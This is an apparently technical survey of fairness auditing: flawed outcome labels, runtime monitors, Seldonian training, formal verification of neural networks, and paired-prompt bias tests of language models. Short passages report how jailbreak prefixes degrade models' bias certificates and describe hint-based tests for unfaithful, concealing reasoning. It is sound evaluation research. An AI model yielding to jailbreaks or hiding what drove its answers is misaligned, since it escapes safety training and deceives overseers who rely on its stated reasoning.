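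### Outcomes that are wrong or missing

US health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. The algorithm predicts the cost of a patient's care. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar recorded costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

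*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients incur higher costs than equally sick patients from minorities because unequal access to care leads White patients to seek treatment more often. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. More billing data would have made the measurement of costs more precise, but it would not have revealed the disparity.

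When the true outcome is not available, a sensitivity analysis can show how large the errors in the records would have to be to overturn a verdict. Suppose a model selects 80% of the people recorded as qualified, both men and women, so it passes a check of equal opportunity. Suppose also that the records wrongly show a share e of qualified women as unqualified, and that the model selects a share s of those women. The true selection rate for qualified women is then (1 − e) × 0.80 + e × s. If the men's records are correct, the true gap is e × (0.80 − s), which exceeds a 5-point tolerance when

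e > 0.05/(0.80 − s).

| Selection rate among the misrecorded women | Share of qualified women misrecorded that overturns the pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 25% |

If the model selects 80% of the misrecorded women too, this error doesn't matter, however common it is. Recording errors are harmful when they correlate with the model's decisions, which is likely when the model learned from the same faulty records. Sampling error reduces how much recording error the audit can tolerate. If the confidence interval for the gap reaches 3 points, only 2 points are left for recording errors, and the 8.3% in the table falls to 3.3%. To judge whether errors of this size are plausible, the auditor can have experts reassess a random sample of the women recorded as unqualified.

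Sometimes the outcome can be observed only for the people the model selected. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from a group, and 54 of them repay. Nobody knows how many of the 40 rejected applicants would have repaid. If all 40 would have, the lender approved 54 of 94 creditworthy applicants, or 57%. If none would have, it approved every creditworthy applicant. If a second group has the same figures, the equal opportunity gap between the groups could be as large as 43 percentage points in either direction.

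More applicants under the same policy would leave this range unchanged, but approving a few rejected applicants at random would narrow it. If about a quarter of them repaid, that would suggest that around 10 of the 40 would have repaid, and that the lender's rate was about 54/64 = 84%. The tax authority has such data. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to study underpayment, because ordinary audits reveal it only among people the authority already suspected.

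### Certificates for a changed population

An auditor can allow for changes in the population by certifying a model for every population within a stated distance of the tested one. A common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions. Selection by the model is such an event, so if a group's distribution moves by at most η, its selection rate changes by at most η. If two groups' distributions each move by at most η, the gap between their selection rates changes by at most 2η. For example, if an auditor has shown that the gap is at most 3 percentage points, it will stay within 5 percentage points if each group's distribution moves by at most 0.01.

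This certificate makes no assumption about which features change, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which all the change affects whether the model selects people, though most changes have a smaller effect. In the hiring program, raising women's average experience from 10 to 15 years moves their distribution by 38 points but raises their selection rate by only 13 points. To cover a change of that size in both groups, the certificate would have to allow for the gap growing by 76 points, which makes it useless.

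The certificate also requires the model to stay the same, and someone has to choose η before knowing how the population will change. Past differences between one year's applicants and the next can help with that choice, but future changes may differ. It is often easier to keep measuring the model's decisions after deployment.

### Monitoring decisions as they happen

A runtime monitor is a program that updates an estimate of a system's fairness after each decision the system makes in use. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) treats the system as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. In lending, for example, an applicant from one of the groups arrives, the bank approves or rejects the application, and the next applicant arrives. The monitor estimates the unknown probabilities by counting how often each event follows each state. After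 every decision, it reports an interval for the chosen fairness measure. The interval's confidence guarantee can apply to each moment separately or, like that of the anytime-valid intervals used in sequential audits, to all moments together. In tests on simulated lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

This monitor requires each person's group as input and assumes that the probabilities never change. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, allow some of the system's state to be hidden. But they assume that the system has already settled into its long-run behaviour and that the auditor knows an upper bound on how long past states affect its behaviour. If that bound is wrong, the stated error probability may be wrong too.

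Assuming fixed probabilities is a serious restriction when the aim is to detect change. Suppose a bank treats two groups equally for 10,000 applicants from each, and then an update to its model creates a 10-point gap. After another 1,000 applicants from each group, the average gap over the whole period is only 0.9 points. It reaches 5 points only after 10,000 applicants from each group since the update. The monitor could instead use only the latest applicants. By Hoeffding's inequality, a window of 1,476 per group gives a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence for a single check, but repeated checks need a correction. A shorter window reacts faster but has a wider margin.

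Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, estimate current fairness by assuming that change takes a particular form, for example that each lending decision raises or lowers credit scores in a known way. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) models decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias may change, and finds that no single monitoring method suits every kind of change.

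Auditors also need a convenient way to specify what a monitor measures. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) add conditional probabilities to RTLola, an existing language for writing monitors. An auditor can then write a short expression for a property such as the probability of approval given an applicant's group. They argue that earlier monitoring tools had serious shortcomings for fairness because their developers had other uses in mind.

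### Training that can end in "no solution found"

Monitors find unfairness after it has affected people. Seldonian algorithms are training methods that return a model only if it first passes a fairness test. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) describes software for this. The user sets a limit, such as a difference of at most 15 points between the selection rates of men and women, and an error probability δ. The software trains a candidate model on one part of the data, aiming for both accuracy and fairness, then tests it on the rest using a bound such as Hoeffding's inequality. If the test doesn't show with enough confidence that the model meets the limit, the software returns "No Solution Found".

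With a 5-point limit, 2,000 people per group in the test data and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of √(ln 20/2,000) = 3.9 points, so the candidate passes only if its observed gap is at most 1.1 points. The probability that the algorithm returns a model over the limit is at most 5%, but the share of returned models that are over the limit can be higher. For example, if every candidate were over the limit, the few that passed would all be over it.

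The test data must be separate from the training data, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and look fairer there than it is. For the same reason, a developer who gets "No Solution Found" should not keep adjusting the model and retesting it on the same test data.

Hoag and colleagues tested the software on synthetic house prices, requiring similar accuracy in two postal areas. It returned models only once it had about 1,000 data points. These models were less accurate than ordinary linear regression but never violated the requirement on new data, whereas the regression models always did.

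The guarantee assumes that the data represent the people the model will assess. In 2022 Stephen Giguere and co-workers extended the approach to demographic shift, in which the mix of demographic groups changes but the people within each group remain similar. Suppose a model selects 50% of men, 50% of women under 40 and 30% of women aged 40 or over. If 20% of the women in the data are 40 or over, the women's selection rate is 46%, 4 points below the men's. If half the women who later apply are 40 or over, their rate is 40% and the gap is 10 points.

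A developer who can't predict the new mix exactly can give a range, and the test then uses the least favourable mix within it. Here the gap stays within 5 points as long as no more than 25% of the women are over 40, although a real test would need a margin for sampling error. The guarantee would still fail if, for example, the older women who applied later had less experience than those in the data, because the model might then select fewer than 30% of them.

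## Proving fairness from the model itself

A verifier who has a model's code or weights can reason about every possible input, including people who don't appear in any dataset. Proving that two groups have similar selection rates still requires a population model, but proving individual fairness doesn't, because that property must hold for every pair of similar people, however rare.

### Calculating selection rates under a population model

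*Fairness, Correctness, and Automation* (Drews, 2020) presents FairSquare, the first tool to automatically certify that a program meets a given fairness property. FairSquare treats the inputs that lead to an offer as a region in space, with one dimension per feature. It fills this region with boxes whose probabilities are easy to calculate under the population model. The boxes found so far give a lower bound on the selection rate, and boxes that fill the rejection region give an upper bound.

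Two boxes are enough to verify the hiring program. The first contains everyone with more than five years of experience, which covers 84.1% of women, so at least that share of women get offers. The second contains everyone with five years or less and a college outside the top five. It covers 2.2% of men, and the program rejects all of them, so at most 97.8% of men get offers. The ratio of the two rates is therefore at least 0.841/0.978 = 0.86. This proves the program passes the 80% rule, even though the verifier hasn't yet counted the women who get offers because of their college.

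Neural networks are much harder, because the edge of the region usually slopes and boxes can only approximate it. Bastani and colleagues report that the largest network in FairSquare's benchmark had 37 parameters. Their tool VeriFair estimates the rates by sampling, so it only has to run the network. It was faster than FairSquare on each of the 12 largest problems in that benchmark. It also verified a sketch-classifying network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for the verification.

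Other methods lie between these two. Weighted model integration, the general form of FairSquare's calculation, adds up probability over all the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. Justicia (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) translates a classifier into a formula in which some variables are random, and can search for the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates. Sun and colleagues (2021) learn a Markov chain from a network's behaviour and check group fairness on the chain, with a probabilistic guarantee.

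### What an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ covers

A small change to the population model can reverse the verdict. If women's average experience is 8 years instead of 10, the hiring program makes offers to 73.2% of women, the ratio falls to 0.75, and the program fails. The verdict changes at an average of about 8.8 years.

The ratio also depends on how the notation is read. Bastani and colleagues write the distribution of women's experience as normal(10, 5), and the figures above were calculated with 5 as the standard deviation. Reading the second number in each distribution as a variance instead gives a ratio of 0.99. FairSquare and VeriFair would correctly confirm either ratio, because each is right for the population used to calculate it.

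VeriFair's error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ covers only the risk of misleading random draws. It doesn't cover a wrong population model, an unsuitable fairness criterion, or a later change to the program. If there is a 1% chance that women's true average experience is below 8.8 years, then the chance that a certificate is wrong about the real applicants is also about 1%, a hundred million times the stated error probability. Reducing that chance would require better data about applicants.

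A verifier who is unsure of the population can check a range of population models instead of one. If women's average experience is between 9 and 11 years, the least favourable value is 9. The ratio there is 0.81, so the program passes across the whole range.

### Searching for two people the model treats differently

Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model rejects one in ten qualified women because they are women and one in ten qualified men because they are men. The rates match, but the model has discriminated against both. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, therefore verify a form of individual fairness, which requires that changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision. If s is the protected attribute and x stands for all the other features, the model f must satisfy

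f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x, s₁ and s₂.

This is the condition of Dwork and colleagues, with the distance set to 0 between two people who differ only in the protected attribute and 1 between any other two people.

To check fairness, the verifier makes two copies of the network and gives them the same values of x but different values of s. A solver then searches for inputs on which the copies disagree. If it finds any, they give a counterexample in the form of two specific people whom the model treats differently. If it proves that none exist, the model is fair for every input in the permitted range. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

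The search is slow because each hidden neuron in these networks outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, which means about 10¹⁵ combinations for 50 neurons. Biswas and Rajan ran a standard solver for up to 30 hours on each of 25 networks that predict income, credit risk or customers' responses to a bank's marketing, and it reached an answer for only one.

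Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, divides the input space into boxes. Within a small box, many neurons always output zero, and removing them leaves a smaller network that behaves identically there. With 30 minutes per network, Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of the 25 networks. Biswas and Rajan count these as "verified", but Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction* that all 19 verdicts were violations. The other six networks were left undecided, so Fairify proved none of the 25 fair.

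If the solver still cannot reach a result for an individual box, Fairify removes further neurons that output zero in 1,000 simulated runs but might not always do so. A proof for that box then applies to the reduced network, so the developer has to deploy that network instead of the original for the proof to hold.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker property, which ignores a disagreement between two decisions unless the network's confidence in at least one of them is above a threshold. The threshold also makes it possible to allow small differences in the other features. Without it, almost any useful network would fail, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the line between acceptance and rejection.

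The tested networks had up to 50 neurons. For German credit data, verification proved fairness by sex and by age at a confidence threshold of 0.5, taking about 10 seconds for each. For COMPAS data, it found counterexamples by sex at every threshold tried. For ethnicity, it found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and a proof at 0.999 that took almost three hours. That proof applies only to people whose decisions the network makes with more than 99.9% confidence, and there may be very few of them.

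### Certifying part of the input space

One counterexample shows that a network isn't fair for everyone, but the network may still be fair for nearly everyone. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates what share of the input space it can prove fair. The paper illustrates this with a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and experience from 0 to 5 years. The 30 combinations of score and experience give 30 pairs of people who differ only in sex.

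FairQuant first calculates an interval that must contain the network's output for all women, and another for all men. A positive output means an offer. Over the whole input space, the intervals are too wide to certify any pair, so FairQuant splits the space by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.00 and 2.36 for men. Everyone with these scores gets an offer, so changing a person's sex makes no difference. That certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Another split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, which brings the total to 60%. At least one of the remaining 12 pairs is unfair, because a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets an offer and a man with the same score and experience doesn't.

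*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, by Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), presents Libra, a tool that takes a similar approach. The user sets a budget for the analysis, and Libra skips any part of the input space that would exceed it. In one example, a small network decides on loans from the amount requested and the applicant's age. With amounts scaled from 0 to 1, Libra proves that age makes no difference below 0.54 (54% of the range), finds bias from 0.54 to 0.75 (21%), and skips amounts above 0.75 (25%) because analysing them would exceed the budget.

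The next table gives results for both tools. For Libra, "settled" means the tool showed each part of that share to be either fair or biased.

| Tool and data | Hidden neurons | Result for the input space | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libra, Adult | 20 | 99.9% settled | 1.5 hours |
| Libra, Adult | 80 | 61% settled | 10.4 hours |
| Libra, Adult | 320 | 24% settled | 9.7 hours |
| Libra, Adult | 1,280 | No result | Over 13 hours |
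| FairQuant, Adult | 24 | 91% fair, 9% undecided | 3 seconds |
| FairQuant, Adult | 128 | 19% fair, 81% undecided | 4 minutes |
| FairQuant, COMPAS | 10,000 | 98% fair, 2% unfair | 101 seconds |

FairQuant settled every input for the COMPAS network with 10,000 neurons but only 19% of inputs for an Adult network with 128. A likely reason is that the Adult data have 13 input features and the COMPAS data have 6, so the Adult network has a far larger space to search. Urban and colleagues also argue that the size of the input space matters more than the size of the network. When they limited the analysis of the 1,280-neuron network to single white people aged 53 or under with blue-collar jobs in the private sector, Libra settled over 99.9% of that group's inputs in under half an hour.

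FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks in its tests, so none was fair over its whole input space.

Decision trees already divide the input space into boxes, so for models made of them, the verifier can return readable rules instead of a percentage. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara et al., 2022) describes a verifier that generates conditions that guarantee fair treatment for anyone who meets them.

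Certifying the decisions for particular people takes less computation. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes FairNNV, which does this for people in the Adult data. For two networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons, it certified 89% and 87% of the people tested when only the protected attribute could change, in under a second each. When the other features could also vary by up to 0.10, the shares fell to 22% and 27%, and each check of the larger network took about 99 seconds on average. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because anyone close enough to the line between the two decisions will fail the wider test, however fair the network is.

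### How to read a partial proof

FairQuant's percentages give equal weight to every combination of features, including combinations that hardly anyone has, so the certified share of the input space can differ from the share of people it covers. In Libra's loan example, the biased range covers 21% of possible amounts, but if half of all applicants request amounts in that range, the bias could affect half of all applicants. Both tools can weight the inputs by a population model. The verifier could also use a random sample of real applicants to estimate how many fall in the certified part.

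The uncertified part may also be fair, because the calculated bounds can be too loose. The following example is adapted from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026). A network has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. One hidden neuron receives x₁ + 6x₂ and the other receives x₁ − 6x₂, and each outputs zero if its input is negative. The network's output is 1.7 minus a tenth of the sum of the two neurons' outputs.

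Each neuron can reach 14, so simple interval arithmetic puts the lowest possible output at 1.7 − 2.8 = −1.1. This bound allows both decisions, so it proves nothing. But the two neurons reach 14 only at opposite values of x₂, 1 and −1. Their sum is never more than 16, so the true minimum is 0.1 and the decision is always positive.

Splitting the range of x₂ into 20 slices of width 0.1 completes the proof, because the calculated sum within each slice is at most 16.6, which puts the output at 0.04 or more. But cutting each of 13 inputs into 20 slices would create more than 10¹⁶ boxes, so tools like FairQuant choose carefully where to split.

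An "unknown" result is not evidence of fairness. For one German credit network, Fairify ran for 30 minutes without finding a counterexample or certifying any of the input space. FairQuant found nine counterexamples for the same network and certified 99.8% of the input space in just over a second.

### Repairing a network with a proof

When verification finds discrimination, the developer can try to repair the network. Ma and colleagues' tool, ProF, starts with 100 people from the training data. For each person, it considers everyone who differs only in the protected attribute, or who also differs slightly in other features if the user allows this. ProF first retrains the network so that similar people produce similar inputs to the final layer. A solver then looks for the smallest change to that layer that gives each person the same decision as everyone similar to them. The solver uses calculated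 bounds that contain all possible outputs, so any solution it finds is a proof that decisions are the same within each of those 100 groups.

Ma and colleagues repaired networks trained on four datasets. The next table shows the average share of people for whom changing the protected attribute could change the decision.

| People checked | Before repair | After ProF | After the best earlier method |
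|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 used for the repair | 9.22% | 0% | 2.78% |
| The full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | 3.02% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 1.31% |

Only the zero result is proven. The other two, reductions of 95.93% and 93.16%, were measured on networks that still discriminate in some cases. Random inputs may also miss cases that a deliberate search would find. Ma and colleagues ran four tools that search for discriminatory inputs, and these found 84% to 95% fewer on average after the repair. But for race in the Adult data, one tool still found 74% as many as before. The repairs took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

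Ma and colleagues tested ProF only on small networks and tabular data, but it should work on larger networks because it requires only that the final layer be linear. The hardest part of the solver's task depends on the number of people in the repair set, not the size of the network. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's running time could still grow exponentially in the worst case.

Zhang and Sun avoid repair by keeping the network fair throughout training. They first use a verifier to prove that the starting network is fair, which is relatively easy to do before the network has learned to be accurate. They then allow only updates that provably preserve fairness, so the trained network needs no further verification for this property.

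None of these methods yet provides such proofs for large language models. NNV3, the toolkit that includes FairNNV, supports many kinds of network, but as of September 2026 it couldn't handle attention layers, which let language models relate each word to the others.

### Features that stand in for the protected attribute

The main objection to these proofs of individual fairness is that they change the protected attribute without changing anything related to it. In the hiring program, sex is not an input, so changing it cannot affect the decision and the program passes. Yet women get offers less often, because in the population model they have less experience. Any developer can pass the test by deleting the protected attribute from the inputs. Urban and colleagues warn that a network can still discriminate through other features, for example by using postcode to infer race.

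One suggestion is to treat a stand-in for a protected attribute, such as postcode, as the protected attribute itself. Libra can then check whether changing only an applicant's postcode changes a loan decision. This works well for features that shouldn't affect the decision at all. But if a verifier treated experience this way, the hiring program would fail, as would any other program that takes experience into account. Someone still has to decide which features can legitimately affect the decision.

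Another reply is to let the other features vary a little as well. Biswas and Rajan give the example of treating people as similar if their ages differ by up to five years, and Ma and colleagues allow a difference of one working hour per week. Small allowances don't cover large differences between groups. An allowance that covered the five-year gap in average experience would require the same decision for people with three and eight years of experience, which would rule out the program's cut-off at five years.

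Bastani and colleagues offer a third option, path-specific causal fairness. Under this definition, sex may not affect the decision directly, but it may do so through features the verifier considers relevant to the job, such as a degree. To check this, the verifier needs a model of how those features depend on sex, so the proof again relies on assumptions about the population.

Comparing selection rates under a population model detects the effect of stand-ins without anyone having to name them. It reveals the 13-point gap in the hiring program, but it can't show whether the difference in experience justifies that gap.

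## Testing language models with paired prompts

Methods for proving fairness don't yet work on large language models, so auditors test these models by sampling their answers. This is harder than sampling decisions on application forms. A form has fixed fields, but users can type anything into a chatbot, so there is no fixed set of inputs to sample. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. When the answers are paragraphs instead of yes or no, somebody has to judge whether two of them differ in a way that matters.

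### Changing one attribute at a time

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor writes two prompts that differ only in a protected attribute and compares the model's answers. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applies this test to language models that grade call-centre workers and reports how often a yes-or-no judgment changes.

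The attribute has to be irrelevant to the request. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) exclude questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, because a good answer may depend on who is asking.

Auditors can summarise yes-or-no answers by the flip rate or by the gap in selection rates. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, the answer is yes only for the man in 75 and only for the woman in 65. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes, is 14%. The gap in selection rates, which subtracts the changes favouring women from those favouring men, is 1 percentage point. In this example, the change of wording affects many individual decisions but hardly favours either group.

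### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Results on a fixed list of prompts apply only to that list. Chaudhary and colleagues instead define a probability distribution over sets of prompts, where the prompts in a set differ only in the group they mention. They draw n sets independently, give every prompt to the model, and have an automated judge label each set of answers as biased or unbiased. They use these labels to estimate p, the probability that the judge finds no bias in the answers to a randomly drawn set.

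Their certificate is a Clopper-Pearson interval for p, a method from 1934 that works at any sample size. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is the value of p at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which a result no better than this would occur only 2.5% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 sets per certificate. If all 50 are unbiased, the lower limit solves

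p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929,

and the interval runs from 93% to 100%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower limit of only 81%. One biased set moves the Clopper-Pearson limit down to 89%, and five give an interval of 78% to 97%. No result from 50 sets can show that p is above 93%. To show that it is at least 99%, the auditor needs 368 sets without a single biased one.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turns this procedure into a programming language, in which a short program defines the distribution, the judge and the number of samples. One example asks the model to complete a sentence for a male engineer and for a female engineer, with the same randomly assembled instructions before each, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the judge found no bias in any of the 1,000 pairs, the lower limit would be 99.6%.

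The certificate covers only the distribution that the auditor chose. The 2024 paper compared answers about men and women for 250 sentences about professions, after putting different kinds of text before the prompts. A jailbreak is a text written to make a model ignore its safety training. The next table gives the average limits for four models from that time.

| Model | After random text | After variations on known jailbreaks |
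|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% to 100% | 44% to 67% |
| GPT-4 | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% to 100% | 92% to 100% |

Mistral's two intervals don't overlap, although the model and the sentences are the same. Neither column describes ordinary use, because few people start with random text or a jailbreak. Some of the good results came from refusals, since a model that answers neither prompt counts as unbiased.

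The results also depend on the settings that control how the model picks its words. *Lumos* tests whether two small models reveal private email addresses. With one answer per prompt at the default settings, the interval for the chance of a safe answer was 94% to 99% for both models. When a verifier covered every answer the models could generate, the average lower and upper limits on that chance were 39% and 90% for one model and 52% and 76% for the other.

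### When the judge is wrong

An auditor can read only a few hundred answers, so most tests use an automated judge. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their judge for the profession sentences with human raters, and the two agreed in 76% of cases. The share of sets that the judge labels unbiased can differ from the share that people would label unbiased by as much as the rate of disagreement, however many samples are tested. If the 24% disagreement rate also holds for the certified prompts, a lower limit of 93% on the share labeled unbiased by the judge guarantees only 69% (93 − 24) by human ratings.

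*QuantiBias* (2026) tests whether compressing a language model makes it more biased. It has two judges from different vendors label every answer, and checks their labels against a sample labelled by people. A compressed model fails if, for example, its rate of endorsing stereotypes rises by at least 3 points and the 95% interval for that rise lies entirely above zero. The human sample is a more important safeguard than the second judge, because both judges can make the same mistakes.

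Scoring errors are most harmful when they depend on the group. In Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a model that scores answers during training gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male. A paired test that used such a model as the judge would show a gap even between identical answers. Demir and colleagues address this by scoring both answers under the same prompt. They take the answer written for the man, change its gendered words to fit a woman, and compare it with the woman's answer under the woman's prompt.

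### Paraphrasing as a control

Even with a perfect judge, a changed answer doesn't show that the attribute caused the change, since language models also change their answers when a prompt is reworded without altering its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this with 919 medical vignettes, short case descriptions followed by a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. They kept only vignettes in which the patient's gender was clinically irrelevant. Swapping the gendered words changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%.

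That is about 137 vignettes against 130, a difference with a one-sided p-value of 27%. An auditor who reported only the first figure would have blamed gender for changes that mostly happen under any rewording. For a model with 70 billion parameters, both rates were about half as high, at 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was significant (p = 3.8%).

The control works only if the paraphrase changes about as many words as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate for one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore had another language model rewrite each prompt up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens (words or parts of words) was within half a percentage point of the target. In one vignette, the gender swap altered a single token, and the paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

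They then repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. The data consist of 100 vignettes, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Testing each question with four kinds of edit, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. After a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12, only 5 tests were significant. No significant result involved gender, and all 5 came from the smaller model when the text was edited into a "colourful" style with exclamations and words like "really".

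A test of whether an edit changes a model's answers should compare the edit with paraphrasing as well as with rerunning the same prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect when compared with rerunning the prompt, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrasing.

These results don't prove that the models ignore gender. For the 919 vignettes, the p-value corresponds to a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the true excess over paraphrasing could be as high as 3 points. With 100 vignettes, the uncertainty is larger. Yang and colleagues also note that a paraphrase may shift the meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict. Showing that gender has no more than a tolerable effect would require an equivalence test against the paraphrase rate.

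### Shifts too small to change the answer

A flip rate ignores any shift that stops short of changing the answer. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85% when the patient's gender changes. The answer is still most likely "yes", so there is usually no flip. Yang and colleagues capture such shifts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

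JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) × log₂(P(k)/M(k)).

Here P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer k before and after the edit, and M is their average. In the example, M gives "yes" a probability of 90%. The two KL terms are 0.024 and 0.018, so the divergence is 0.021.

For each vignette, the auditor calculates one divergence for the gender swap and another for the paraphrase, and subtracts the second from the first. A paired t-test then divides the average difference by its standard error. Pairing helps because any edit moves the probabilities a lot when a vignette is a close call, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.

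In simulations with known effects, the divergence detected moderate effects reliably, while flip rates did hardly better than chance. The gap was largest when nearly all answers were the same. For one of the medical questions, the smaller model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, so there were almost no flips to count.

Yang and colleagues also found clear gender bias when they used the same framework on a different task, in which two models read 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and named each person's profession. For the larger model, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about 0.49. That would reduce a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%. But the model nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100%, so changing the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more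 answers than paraphrasing did. On a smaller sample of 1,724, the flip rate for the smaller model was no longer significant (p = 9.3%), but the divergence still was (p = 0.002%).

Such a shift would rarely change a confident classification, but it could affect a system that ranks candidates by score. Measuring divergence also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal, and it doesn't suit answers of several paragraphs.

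### Audits of loan and hiring decisions

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and co-workers published DiscrimEval, a set of prompts about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They reported discrimination by the model Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of the scenarios on two Llama models and compared a reference profile, a 60-year-old white man, with 14 variants that changed the gender, race or age. The table shows how some of these changes affected the log-odds of a "yes".

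| Change from the reference profile | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Non-binary | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| Black | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Aged 20 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Aged 100 | −0.16 | −0.72 |

A rise of 1.00 would increase a 50% chance of approval to 73%. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect on either model than a paraphrase of the same size.

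This null result is weaker than it looks because the tests measured how far the answers moved but not in which direction. Suppose paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the rest, while describing the applicant as Black raises them by 1 in every scenario. Both edits move the answers equally far, but only the second consistently favours a group. Yang and colleagues used a directional test for the biographies but not here, because each profile differed from a single reference rather than being one of two opposite swaps.

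Audits that measure a gap avoid most of this problem. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, for example, changes in random directions would largely cancel out across the 24,024 pairs of profiles. But the gap can't show whether the models reacted to race or to something else the names suggest, such as social class.

Other irrelevant details affect models' decisions. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 language models on 3,000 vignettes from ten high-stakes fields. They report an average bias of 5.8% from changing a person's credentials or prestige, and 5.0% from restating the facts in a positive or negative way.

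### Template prompts and real use

Many paired-prompt tests insert the name of a racial group into a template such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who draws cartoons". In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) used three sets of templates to test whether models recognise the tone of a sentence. Most models mistook neutral or positive sentences for negative ones more often when the sentence contained "White" than when it contained the names of other groups.

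Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is real bias against White people. American texts often mention race when a person isn't White and leave it out when the person is, so "White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase, and they hypothesize that the models are reacting to that. If they are right, a paraphrase with the same number of changed words would correct for the unusual wording only if it were equally unusual.

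Templates can also hide bias. Karvonen and Marks found differences in interview rates once their prompts included realistic details about the employer. Demir and colleagues add that forced-choice tests miss differences that appear only in open-ended answers, such as a more patronising tone or different assumptions about what the person can do. An auditor can reduce both problems by changing the attribute in prompts that real users have sent. The results then apply to that group of users, and the auditor still needs a judge for the open-ended answers.

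### Testing written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors use altered prompts to test whether that reasoning is faithful. In a common test, the auditor adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and looks at the cases where the model's answer changes. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the auditor counts it as unfaithful. But some of those answers would have changed after any edit, and in those cases leaving out the hint isn't evidence of concealment.

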